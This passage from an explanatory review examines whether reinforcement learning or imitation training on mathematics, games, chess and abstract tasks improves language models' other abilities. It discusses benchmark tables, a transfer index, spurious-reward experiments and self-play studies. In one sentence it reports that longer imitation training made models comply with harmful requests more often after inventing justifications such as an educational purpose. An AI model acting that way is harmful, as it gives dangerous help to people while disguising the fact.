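| MATH500 (mixed problems) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| **Other reasoning** | | | |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
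| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| **Non-reasoning** | | | |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The reinforcement-learned copy improved on every benchmark. The imitation copy improved almost as much on three of the four mathematics benchmarks but got much worse on all the non-reasoning ones. On the four other reasoning tasks, the reinforcement-learned copy averaged 51.0 (the paper mistakenly reports 60.0) and the imitation copy averaged 45.3.

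### The Transferability Index

To express transfer as one number, Huan and colleagues divide the gain on other tasks by the gain on mathematics:

gain of a group = average over its benchmarks of (new score − old score)/old score

Transferability Index = 100 × (gain of the other group)/(gain of the mathematics group).

The copy trained with reinforcement learning has relative gains of 3.285, 3.086, 0.454 and 0.211 on the four mathematics benchmarks, which average 1.759. Its relative gains on the non-reasoning benchmarks are 1.820, 0.093, 0.012 and 0.140, which average 0.516. The index is the second average divided by the first, 0.516/1.759, or 29 per cent. For the copy trained by imitation, the same calculation gives −0.648/1.570, or −41 per cent.

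The 29 per cent comes mostly from CoQA. The CoQA score rose by 18 points from a very low start, which counts as a gain of 182 per cent, whereas a rise of 27 points on MATH500 counts as only 45 per cent. Without CoQA, the index falls to about 5 per cent. A Llama model in the audit has an index of 76 for a similar reason. Its CoQA score rose from 0.2 to 0.7 per cent, while its average relative change on the other three benchmarks was negative.

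Dividing by the mathematics gain can also give a worse index to a model that lost less on other tasks. Huan and colleagues trained a second imitation copy on shorter solutions, written without a long chain of thought. It lost an average of 45 per cent on the non-reasoning tasks, against 65 for the first copy, but its index is far worse, at −250, because it gained much less in mathematics.

On the other reasoning tasks, the paper reports an index of 80 for reinforcement learning and 69 for imitation. Recalculating the index from the scores in the table gives 84 and 86, so by this measure imitation did no worse. But both recalculated figures depend on ACPBench, where the untrained model scored 10.7 per cent, less than half of what guessing among four options would give. It probably failed to answer in the required format, and either kind of training fixed that. Without ACPBench, the index is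 15 for reinforcement learning and about zero for imitation.

The experiment is therefore better evidence that brief imitation training can damage a model than that reinforcement learning on mathematics greatly improves its other abilities. The clearest gains from reinforcement learning were in science and programming, which also benefit from careful step-by-step reasoning. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compared individual skills and similarly found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved other skills better than imitation did, but that its gains outside mathematics were limited.

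### How far training moves a model

Huan and colleagues explain the difference by how much each kind of training changes the model. They first examined its internal representations, the numbers it computes in each layer as it processes a text. They reduced these to two dimensions by principal component analysis and measured how far the average position moved during training. On mathematics it moved 8.5 units with reinforcement learning and 19.2 with imitation. On the non-reasoning tasks, where the scores differed most, the distances were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, so distance alone does not explain the difference in scores.

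The models' next-token probabilities fit the explanation better. The researchers measured the change in these probabilities with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. On the instruction-following test, the divergence was 0.019 for the reinforcement-learned copy and 0.283 for the copy that imitated shorter solutions.

In one example, both copies were asked to repeat a request and then write a resignation email. The copy trained with reinforcement learning did so, and only 14 tokens in its response differed from what the base model would likely have produced. For the copy trained on long solutions, 158 tokens differed, many of them words like "Wait" and "Hmm" that belong in a mathematical solution. That copy spent more than 3,000 tokens going in circles about what the user wanted.

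In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts, so training mainly strengthens things it was already fairly likely to write. In imitation, it has to reproduce another model's text, even if it would be unlikely to write that text itself. The later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, presented at ICML in 2026, concludes that transfer depends on whether the model learns from its own text. Supervised training can also transfer if it uses the model's own text.

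But what a model learns from a teacher depends on more than the subject of the questions. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied a method in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model guides it. Student models that practised only on programming or science questions generally got better at mathematics, and the relationship between teacher and student could matter more than the subject. The imitation copy's gain in graduate science may likewise come from its teacher's general way of answering rather than from the mathematics.

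### Longer solutions, longer training and more attempts

Imitation does not always transfer badly. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, a different team from the one behind ADeLe, compared five kinds of training:

- Further pretraining on mathematical text improved one model on six of eight general reasoning tests and another on four.
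- Fine-tuning on ten million questions and answers from mathematics, science and engineering improved four scores and lowered three.
- Imitating short mathematical solutions lowered six of the eight scores in each of two models, although the average loss was only about a point.
- Imitating 817 long mathematical solutions improved a model with 32 billion parameters on all six general tests. On logic-grid puzzles, it rose from 26.4 to 44.5 per cent.
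- Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved most scores. One 32-billion-parameter model rose from 54.8 to 63.9 per cent on logic questions but stayed at 53.0 in graduate science.

The most informative comparison kept the questions the same and changed only the solutions. Before training, the model scored 65.4 per cent on logic questions. Training it to imitate about a thousand long solutions, most of them mathematical, raised its score to 73.9 per cent, while training it on short versions rewritten by GPT-4o lowered its score to 59.6 per cent. The mathematical content was much the same, so the difference must come from the length and style of reasoning. The long solutions included checking and second attempts, and models trained on them also wrote much longer answers to questions about other subjects.

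The results depend on the details of testing. Zhou, Xu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's score in graduate science from 39.4 to 51.0 per cent. In their audit, Huan and colleagues report that the score of a model with the same name and starting point fell from 37.5 to 29.3 per cent. The teams may have used different versions of the model or different prompts.

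Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that earlier experiments stopped imitation training too soon. They also found weak transfer after training Qwen3-14B-Base for one pass through 20,000 long solutions. Over eight passes, however, many scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and passed their starting level. Programming rose from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent, and instruction following from 64.2 to 68.9. Huan and colleagues had stopped after one and a half passes, so they may have tested their imitation-trained models near the low point.

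Longer training also had drawbacks. Models complied with harmful requests more often, after generating a justification such as an educational purpose. One model from another family, InternLM, improved greatly in mathematics and science but got worse at following instructions. The smallest models mostly learned to write at length, with little or no gain in accuracy.

Another objection is that a model trained by reinforcement learning learns from many attempts at each problem, while a model trained by imitation often gets only one solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched the amount of data in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. Reinforcement learning with eight attempts per problem raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitation with one solution per problem did worse, but imitation with 138,000 attempts, the same total as in reinforcement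 learning, did about as well. Nearly 100,000 of those attempts had wrong final answers, though they may have contained useful steps.

Imitation training on the best data outperformed reinforcement learning, but 90 per cent of that data came from a copy of the model already trained with reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that imitation can pass on the benefits of reinforcement learning, not that developers can do without it. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) had also found that plain imitation can match reinforcement learning with suitable data. The name of the training method is therefore less informative than what the model practised on and for how long.

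### The same mathematics in a different model

Most of these experiments used Qwen models. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train both Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
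| Graduate science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Common sense about time | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Questions about a passage | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |

On eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and gained only two points on MATH500, so the models differed in more than their family. Even so, the result rules out the claim that reinforcement learning on mathematics improves planning or common sense in every starting model.

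It also weakens the original finding for Qwen. Before training, the model scored 54.3 per cent on planning in the new experiment, compared with 10.7 per cent in the earlier one, which supports the suspicion that the earlier score reflected a problem with answer format. On the four non-reasoning benchmarks shared by the two studies, the new scores give a Transferability Index of about 125 per cent with CoQA and −1 per cent without it.

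Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by supposing that a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. In their mathematical model, reinforcement learning strengthens the strategies that work on the training problems and preserves their relative frequencies. Suppose the untrained model uses algebra 20 per cent of the time, trial and error 30 per cent, and recall 50 per cent, and only algebra and trial and error work on the training problems. In the extreme case, training removes recall completely. If the relative frequencies of the other two strategies carry over to a new task, the model will use trial and error 30/(20 + 30), or 60 per cent, of the time. It becomes twice as likely to choose the right strategy on a task that needs trial and error, but it fails on one that needs recall.

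Under the theory, the outcome depends on which strategies the new task needs, so a mathematics score alone cannot predict it. Samples of the models' answers partly fit the theory. On 240 questions, Qwen used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. But about 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the untrained model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies may have been new, or just too rare to appear in 16 attempts.

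### Rewards that carry no information

A control experiment makes even the gains in mathematics harder to interpret. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correct answers. The model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH500 before this training.

| What the model received rewards for | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
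|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Its own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Half of all answers, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer placed in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Random rewards cannot teach a model which answers are right, so any gains must have come from bringing out something it could already do or changing how it answered. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly gained little from such rewards or got worse.

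Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code, although it cannot run it. Before training, it wrote code in 65 per cent of its answers and got 60.9 per cent of those right, against 28.0 per cent of the rest. After training with spurious rewards, it wrote code in at least about 90 per cent of its answers. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this change would have raised the score to about 58 per cent, and using code every time would have raised it to 61. Writing code more often can therefore explain at most about half of the gain from random rewards.

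According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, three explanations compete:

- GRPO limits how much one update can change a token's probability. In the revised version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues argue that this limit, called clipping, leaves a bias towards what the model already tended to do, even when rewards are random.
- The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) accordingly proposes that training switches the model towards retrieving stored answers.
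- The effect may depend on how strong a model is rather than on its family. Supporters of this view argue that the clipping bias is too small to matter and report gains from random rewards in models other than Qwen.

Contamination probably explains part of the effect. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

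Some of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that training should at least beat giving the same model a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that small changes in the prompt can substantially shift Qwen-Math's starting score.

If training only brings out existing ability, an untrained model should solve the same problems when given enough tries. Cheng and colleagues gave each model 1,024 tries per problem. On MATH500, training raised Qwen's single-try success rate from 73.0 to 87.1 per cent, but with 1,024 tries the untrained model did slightly better, solving 97.8 per cent against 96.6. On a puzzle task called BoxNet, the trained model solved 51 per cent of problems with 1,024 tries and the untrained model 34 per cent. Training could have created a new ability there, or it could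 have made a very rare strategy common enough to appear.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested how the effect depends on pretraining by applying the same methods to a model at different stages of training. Early versions hardly improved, even with correct rewards. Later versions improved with correct rewards, and some from the middle of training also reached high accuracy with random rewards. How much reinforcement learning can improve a model evidently depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

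Bringing out an ability a model already has is still useful, and it can improve the model's answers in several subjects at once. For example, a model that starts checking its work in both mathematics and science will do better in both. But this kind of gain may be hard to repeat. Shao and colleagues found that models that had already been through reinforcement learning improved very little with nearly any reward. Once a model routinely checks its work, further gains in mathematics have to come from something else, which may not help with science.

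A model can improve greatly in mathematics while making almost no progress in logic. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Base gained about 20 points on MATH500 whichever of four subjects it trained on, including logic and puzzles, but its scores in logic and puzzles hardly improved unless it trained on those subjects.

Huan and colleagues did not train a copy of the model with random rewards in their 2025 experiment. If such a copy had improved as much in science and programming, those gains could not have come from learning to solve mathematics problems correctly.

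### From small open models to frontier models

Small models are useful because researchers can hold everything else constant. A single such experiment can refute a universal claim, for example that training on mathematics never helps with other subjects or that it always does. The size of the effect may differ in larger models, since none of the models in these experiments had more than 32 billion parameters.

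Some evidence suggests that larger models transfer better. The audit by Huan and colleagues included two imitation recipes at both 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. On the non-reasoning tasks, the index rose from −166 to −37 for one recipe and from −35 to −25 for the other at the larger size. Ren and colleagues also found broader gains in stronger models. But two pairs and a handful of Qwen models are weak evidence that the trend extends to far larger systems.

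The training runs are also short. Huan and colleagues used 140 steps of reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350. The curves predicted the later mathematics scores well but were less reliable for programming and planning. If transfer is hard to predict even when training is less than doubled, these experiments provide little evidence about the much longer runs at leading companies.

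Companies also train on many subjects together. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to 48,000 mathematics problems, Qwen scored 30.2 per cent instead of 23.6 on programming contests, and 46.2 instead of 33.1 on AIME 2024, but became slightly worse at following instructions. A developer who saw such a loss could add training to repair it, so the damage in these experiments may never appear in a finished product.

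Contamination is a less relevant explanation for the strongest models. Training on old answers alone cannot explain Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, because nobody had written a proof before. However, the result does not show whether the training behind it improved anything outside mathematics.

The outcome tests in these experiments also leave out most of the higher capabilities in dispute. Huan and colleagues, for example, tested planning with multiple-choice questions about simplified problems. A model can get better at choosing the next valid action from a list without getting better at running a project in which the goals change and nobody supplies the options.

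## Training experiments with games and abstract computation

Mathematics problems and science exams are similar because both require written reasoning that ends in an answer. Games such as tic-tac-toe are less like exams, and patterns of meaningless symbols are even less so. Neither contains facts about the world or copies of exam questions, so if practice at them raises a model's exam scores, the model has either learned a way of reasoning that also works on exams or become better at using what it already knew.

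### Self-play in SPIRAL

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a two-player game with only a jack, a queen and a king), and a game in which players trade resources that they value differently. The same model plays both sides, so the opponent improves as the model does. The model writes out its reasoning before each move. The winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser −1, or both receive 0 for a draw. Training makes the winning side's text more likely and the losing side's less likely, and it requires no examples of good play.

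Some roles are easier to win from than others, so the method subtracts from each reward R a running average b of the rewards for that role in that game:

A = R − b.

Training subtracted the average score for each role, moving first or second, from the result of each game. If the first player at tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 and the second averages −0.4, a win worth 1 counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, models soon stopped writing out their reasoning, and their scores on reasoning tests fell.

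Liu and colleagues tested five models on eight benchmarks. Six covered mathematics, one covered graduate science and one covered many academic subjects.

| Model | Before | After self-play | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

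Training on Kuhn poker alone, a game with three cards, raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, which is 9.4 points of the 10.5-point gain. Such a small game can hardly teach much mathematics, so the training probably helped the model make better use of what it had learned in pretraining.

The game results support this. Before training, the model won 17.5 per cent of its tic-tac-toe games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while random moves won 24.5 per cent. The untrained model probably often failed to name a legal move in the required format. Across six games, the model trained on all three won 59.5 per cent, but a model with ordinary instruction training won 57.6 per cent.

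Liu and colleagues explain the gain in mathematics by three habits of reasoning. They had GPT-4.1 look for these habits in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems, with these results late in training:

| Habit | Games | Mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Going through the possible cases one by one | 72% | 71% |
| Calculating expected values | 78% | 28% |
| Recognising a pattern | 35% | 45% |

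Kuhn poker gives plenty of practice with expected values. For example, a player who holds the queen and faces a bet loses one chip by folding. Calling wins two chips if the opponent holds the jack and loses two if the opponent holds the king. If the probability of the jack is p, calling is worth 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2, so it beats folding when p is above 1/4. Few mathematics problems involve a gamble like this, which may be why the habit of calculating expected values carried over less than the habit of going through cases.

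The habits became more common as the model's mathematics scores rose, but they may not have caused the rise, because a model that writes more detailed solutions will show more of almost any habit.

Another possible explanation is that the gains may not depend on what is rewarded, since Shao and colleagues found that even random rewards raised Qwen's mathematics scores. Liu and colleagues argue against this because training against an opponent that moved at random did not help. This is only partial evidence, because the reward in those games still depended on how the model played. A better control would keep the self-play but reward a side chosen at random.

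### Tricks that work in only one game

Rewarding a model for winning a game reinforces whatever it wrote before it won. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, point out that the reinforced text may be a rule such as "King beats Queen", which is useless outside poker. They add that the rules of a game stay fixed, whereas each step in a mathematics problem can change what remains to be solved. A model can therefore win games without learning to adapt its reasoning as a problem changes.

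Their remedy is to have GPT-4 grade the reasoning in each game. One grade, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract and well structured the reasoning is. The other, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether it deepens and adapts from turn to turn. The adjusted training signal is

A′ = A × φ + 0.2 × ψ.

Suppose A is 1 after a win and −1 after a loss. A win through abstract reasoning that keeps developing counts as 1.2, while a win through a repeated rule of thumb counts as −0.2, so training discourages the rule of thumb even when it wins. After a loss, the abstract reasoning counts as −0.8 and the rule of thumb again as −0.2. The method therefore favours abstract reasoning mainly after a win.

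Feng and colleagues also reran the original method on Qwen3-4B-Base with SPIRAL's official code. The rerun raised the average score on SPIRAL's eight benchmarks from 33.1 to 37.5, a gain of 4.4 points instead of 10.5. Their own method reached 43.3. Some of the differences on individual benchmarks depend on very few questions. AIME 2024, for example, has 30 problems, so the reported doubling from 10 to 20 per cent means three more correct answers.

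The comparison supports the claim that winning alone is a poor predictor of which reasoning will transfer. But GPT-4's grades also add a stronger model's guidance on what counts as good reasoning. Part of the extra gain may come from that guidance, which might also help a model trained on something other than games.

### Imitating a larger model's play

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared games directly with other practice material. A language model wrote 26 new games modelled on SPIRAL's three, including board games with unusual capture rules and card games with unusual scoring rules. A second model programmed each game from the same description, and the researchers rejected games whose two versions gave different results.

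Qwen3-32B played all 29 games against itself, and smaller models learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. For comparison, other copies of the smaller models imitated Qwen3-32B on the same amount of text, from either SPIRAL's three games or ordinary problems in logic, spatial reasoning and competition mathematics. The scores are averages over 13 benchmarks.

| Model | Before | Three games | 29 games | Ordinary problems |
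|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| GLM-4-9B-0414 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | 43.1 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 53.7 |

Training on the 29 games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 17.0 points, and training on ordinary problems raised it by 15.3. Using games instead of ordinary problems therefore accounted for 1.7 points, a tenth of the gain. By the same calculation, the share was 18 per cent for Qwen3-8B-Base and 31 per cent for GLM. Mistral-Nemo scored 5.8 points higher when trained on ordinary problems than when trained on games.

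Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.7 on mathematics after training on the games and 40.6 after training on the ordinary problems, even though about 43 per cent of the ordinary problems were competition mathematics, which was much closer to the tests. The small difference in overall gains therefore doesn't show that games are poor practice. The most likely explanation for the similar overall gains is that the model learned from the same teacher's step-by-step reasoning in both cases.

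Li and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on game records with the reasoning removed, leaving only the moves. It scored 28.8, far below the untrained model. This training also taught the model to answer without reasoning, so the result can't show whether the moves alone had any value. It does show that not every form of game record is good training data.

After the imitation stage, the models played against themselves. With hundreds of variants, a training run rarely repeats one often enough to give a reliable separate average for b. Li and colleagues therefore combined the average result of other recent plays, in about equal weight, with an estimate based on the variant's rules and size. Self-play added 2.4 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 0.3 to 2.8 points for the other models. These figures seem to come from the best point in each run, which would make small gains look more reliable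 than they are.

### A language model trained on chess

Training on chess had narrower effects than training on tic-tac-toe, although chess is far more complex. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from SPIRAL's, first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate discussions of chess and reasoning from games between language models. It then used reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the chess engine Stockfish's rating of each move.

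Training raised the model's chess rating from 1335 to 1776 when it was given a list of legal moves. The original model had played worse than a player that picked legal moves at random, which was rated 1524. Without the list, the trained model still chose an illegal move or gave an unusable answer about 12 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model may depend on memorisation rather than an understanding of strategy.

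| Test | Before | After chess training |
|---|---|---|
| Logic-grid puzzles | 25.9 | 48.0 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 18.6 | 19.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 41.3 | 39.8 |
| CruxEval (predicting what code does) | 73.3 | 72.3 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 85.2 | 83.6 |

The only large gain was on logic-grid puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out, for example, which person lives in which house. The solver tries a possibility, follows its consequences and rules it out if it contradicts a clue, much as a chess player checks candidate moves. The trained model also wrote more steps and checked its answers more often.

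Additional experiments suggest that the chess rewards were not essential. After the chess imitation stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the puzzle score to 42.4, achieving three-quarters of the full gain. The same mathematics training without the chess imitation raised it only to 28.0. Learning to write out chess analysis evidently prepared the model for later training, whatever its subject. Qwen's extended reasoning mode was also off during the tests, so the chess training may partly have restored a way of working the model already had.

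### Cellular automata before language

All these models had been trained on large amounts of text before they played a game, so the games may only have brought out existing abilities. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a new model on abstract tasks before training it on any text.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models using cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at each step by the same rule, which determines each cell's next state based on its neighbours. Conway's Game of Life is the best-known example. Their grids had 12 by 12 cells with ten possible states, and a small, randomly generated neural network supplied the rule.

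Each grid was divided into 36 blocks of two by two cells. A block could take 10,000 forms, and each form was a token in the model's vocabulary, roughly like a word. The model read successive grids and predicted the next token. Every sequence had a new rule, so the model had to infer the rule from the earlier grids and apply it, rather than rely on a memorised one.

After 164 million tokens of this material, the models received ordinary pretraining on text. The largest, with three billion parameters, was trained on 98 billion tokens of text, about 600 times as many as in the first stage. Lee and colleagues measured perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

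Training first on the automata lowered the largest model's final perplexity by about 6 per cent. This model matched the final perplexity of the model trained without automata 1.6 times faster, counting the automata tokens. Results on mathematical text and code improved by 4 to 5 per cent. Training first on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text, ten times the amount of automata data, helped less.

The effect of model size is unclear. On one collection of educational web pages, the improvement grew from 4 per cent at 1.6 billion parameters to 6 per cent at 3 billion. On another collection of web text, it fell from 8.6 per cent at 400 million parameters to 5.8 per cent at 3 billion.

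Reasoning improved less consistently. After further training on school word problems, the share that a model solved at least once in 32 tries rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the score with four tries rose from 25.9 to 36.5 per cent. A programming test showed no statistically significant gain. A model can become noticeably better at predicting text while improving very little at solving problems.

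### Brackets, sorting and other simple procedures

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of abstract tasks. The models completed sequences of balanced brackets, sorted or reversed lists, removed duplicates, and tracked items added to and taken from a stack.

In tests on very small models, different practice tasks improved different skills. Practice with nested brackets raised accuracy from 10 to 98 per cent at finding one item in a list of 30 pairs, plausibly because matching brackets also requires looking back for one earlier item. Practice with a simple cellular automaton improved addition when the digits were written in reverse. Shuffling the symbols within the practice sequences removed the benefit, so exposure to the same symbols was not enough.

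In larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, adding abstract material equal to only 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the ordinary data improved predictions of language, code and informal mathematics. A model trained with this material could match an ordinary one using only 55 per cent as much language data, 67 per cent as much code or 86 per cent as much mathematics. The saving was smallest in mathematics, although sorting and bracket-matching seem closer to mathematics than to ordinary prose. Jiang and colleagues report that the benefits also lasted through later training on language, programming and common-sense tasks.

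These gains are in learning efficiency, which Chollet counts as intelligence. They are also the experiments' clearest evidence that practice without meaningful content can help a model learn something quite different.

Additional practice on abstract tasks did not reliably produce larger gains. In experiments on Wikipedia text and Java code, Jiang and colleagues found no clear relationship between the amount of practice and the improvement. Automata with ten or more cell states helped most after an intermediate amount of training. Further progress on the abstract task is therefore probably a poor predictor of further progress in language.

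### Which parts of the network carry the benefit

Both teams looked for reusable mechanisms inside the models. A language model alternates between attention layers, which let each token draw on earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and are thought to store much of its factual knowledge.

After training the network on automata, Lee and colleagues reset different parts of it to random values, then trained it on text. Resetting the attention layers removed the most benefit. They also looked for attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token. This matching is part of a mechanism called an induction head, which uses what followed the earlier occurrence to predict what comes next. If a text has mentioned "Daniel Litt", for example, the mechanism helps predict "Litt" the next time "Daniel" appears. The trained models had 22 times as many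 of these matching heads as untrained models.

That finding makes the explanation plausible, because following an unfamiliar rule and following an unfamiliar text both require finding relevant earlier examples. But it doesn't prove that these heads caused the improvement, since models also develop them when they learn from text, and the comparison was with models that had learned nothing.

Jiang and colleagues found that attention layers mattered most for pure code and feed-forward layers mattered more for ordinary language. Lee and colleagues found the opposite for web text, where keeping the feed-forward layers did harm. The teams used different abstract tasks, which may explain the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues did rule out the simpler explanation that the benefit came only from the sizes of the trained weights. When they shuffled the weights within each layer, which kept their sizes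 but destroyed their arrangement, most of the benefit disappeared. The models had therefore learned some reusable structure, even if its location depends on the task.

### When practice carries over

Training on more kinds of game helps. With the number of game records held constant, Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 59.1 after training on four kinds of game and 63.5 after training on 23. With all 29 kinds, adding records beyond about 1,000 made little difference. But even one game can produce most of the gain. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, training on Kuhn poker alone gave an average of 42.0 on SPIRAL's eight benchmarks, compared with 43.3 for all three games.

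The best training method is less clear. In the SPIRAL experiments, self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 44.5, while imitating 25,000 expert records raised it to 39.7. Li and colleagues got most of their gain from imitation, even with the same three games, and self-play added little afterwards. They trained on their records eight times, and Ren and colleagues had found that imitating mathematical solutions may not help other skills until after several passes. The length of training may therefore matter as much as the choice between imitation and self-play.

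Gains varied greatly between starting models. Self-play helped base models most and added only 1.4 points to the DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason at length. One would expect this if much of the gain comes from getting a model to reason step by step in the required format. Previous training can't explain all the variation, though, because imitating games raised the GLM model's score by 10.8 points even though it had already learned to follow instructions.

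Gains were generally larger on tests that resembled the practice. Training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate play in the 29 games raised its scores by 28.5 points in logical deduction and 18.9 in tracking positions and objects, but by only 13.2 in mathematics and 6.7 in academic knowledge. The new games improved this model's mathematics more than SPIRAL's three did, and Li and colleagues suggest the reason is that many of them use arithmetic to score a hand or a set of resources. If so, the model was practising some mathematics, and the gain fits Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements.

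As in the experiments with mathematics, nearly all the tests were exams, which reveal little about judgement or social understanding. The negotiation game in SPIRAL may not teach much social understanding, because one player's win is always the other's loss and the model never earns a reward for finding a deal that satisfies both sides.

The closest thing to a social test was another game, Truth and Deception. Qwen3-4B-Base won 49.6 per cent of its games against Gemini before training, 82.8 per cent after practising only negotiation, and 79.9 per cent after practising only tic-tac-toe. Very little of the improvement can therefore have come from learning to deal with other people.

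## Tests on unfamiliar tasks and on tasks people find easy

When training on tic-tac-toe raises a model's exam scores, the training may only have brought out what the model already knew. Testers can look for wider ability more directly by giving a model tasks unlike those in its training data, without training it further. If a model plays chess well because it reasons well, it should also handle unusual positions and learn new games. Testers can also use tasks that people find easy. A model that solves olympiad problems by general reasoning should also be able to count coffee mugs.

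Because outsiders can't see a model's training data, test designers try to make tasks unfamiliar by hiding a game's name, generating positions at random, choosing obscure games or inventing new ones.

### A secret game and new chess puzzles

Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. A model is given each position as text and must name the best next move. A program made the puzzles by playing random games to the middle and keeping the positions with only one best move. Epoch does not name the game or publish the prompt, any positions or the models' answers, so developers can't prepare for the test.

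These are the secret-game puzzles mentioned earlier. Models have improved at them, probably without training on the game after pretraining. Epoch AI also reports that models rebuild large software packages nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results show that models can reason somewhat beyond the material developers concentrate on, but perhaps not far beyond it. Pretraining data probably includes text about a well-known game, and a rare programming language shares many ideas with common ones. Because Epoch keeps the game secret, outsiders also can't judge how closely it resembles other games that models have trained on.

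Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses new positions from a familiar game. A program plays the first six moves for each side at random, and then the chess engine Stockfish continues at a randomly chosen strength. Stockfish at full strength then searches the game for positions where the weaker version missed the only best move. The program discards positions where that move is an obvious capture.

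In December 2025, the best model solved fewer than 40 per cent of the 100 puzzles. Five experienced human players each tried 20 of them and scored 75, 75, 50, 47 and 40 per cent. Their puzzles were slightly harder than average, since models scored about five points lower on them than on the full set. With so few puzzles per player, chance could easily explain why a player rated 2265 scored 50 per cent and one rated 2035 scored 75. The model result is also a year old, so it is weak evidence about current models.

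The two sets are more useful together because their formats are nearly the same. If a new model improved greatly at chess but not at the secret game, chess training would be the likely reason. Similar gains on both would suggest the model had become better at working out moves in general.

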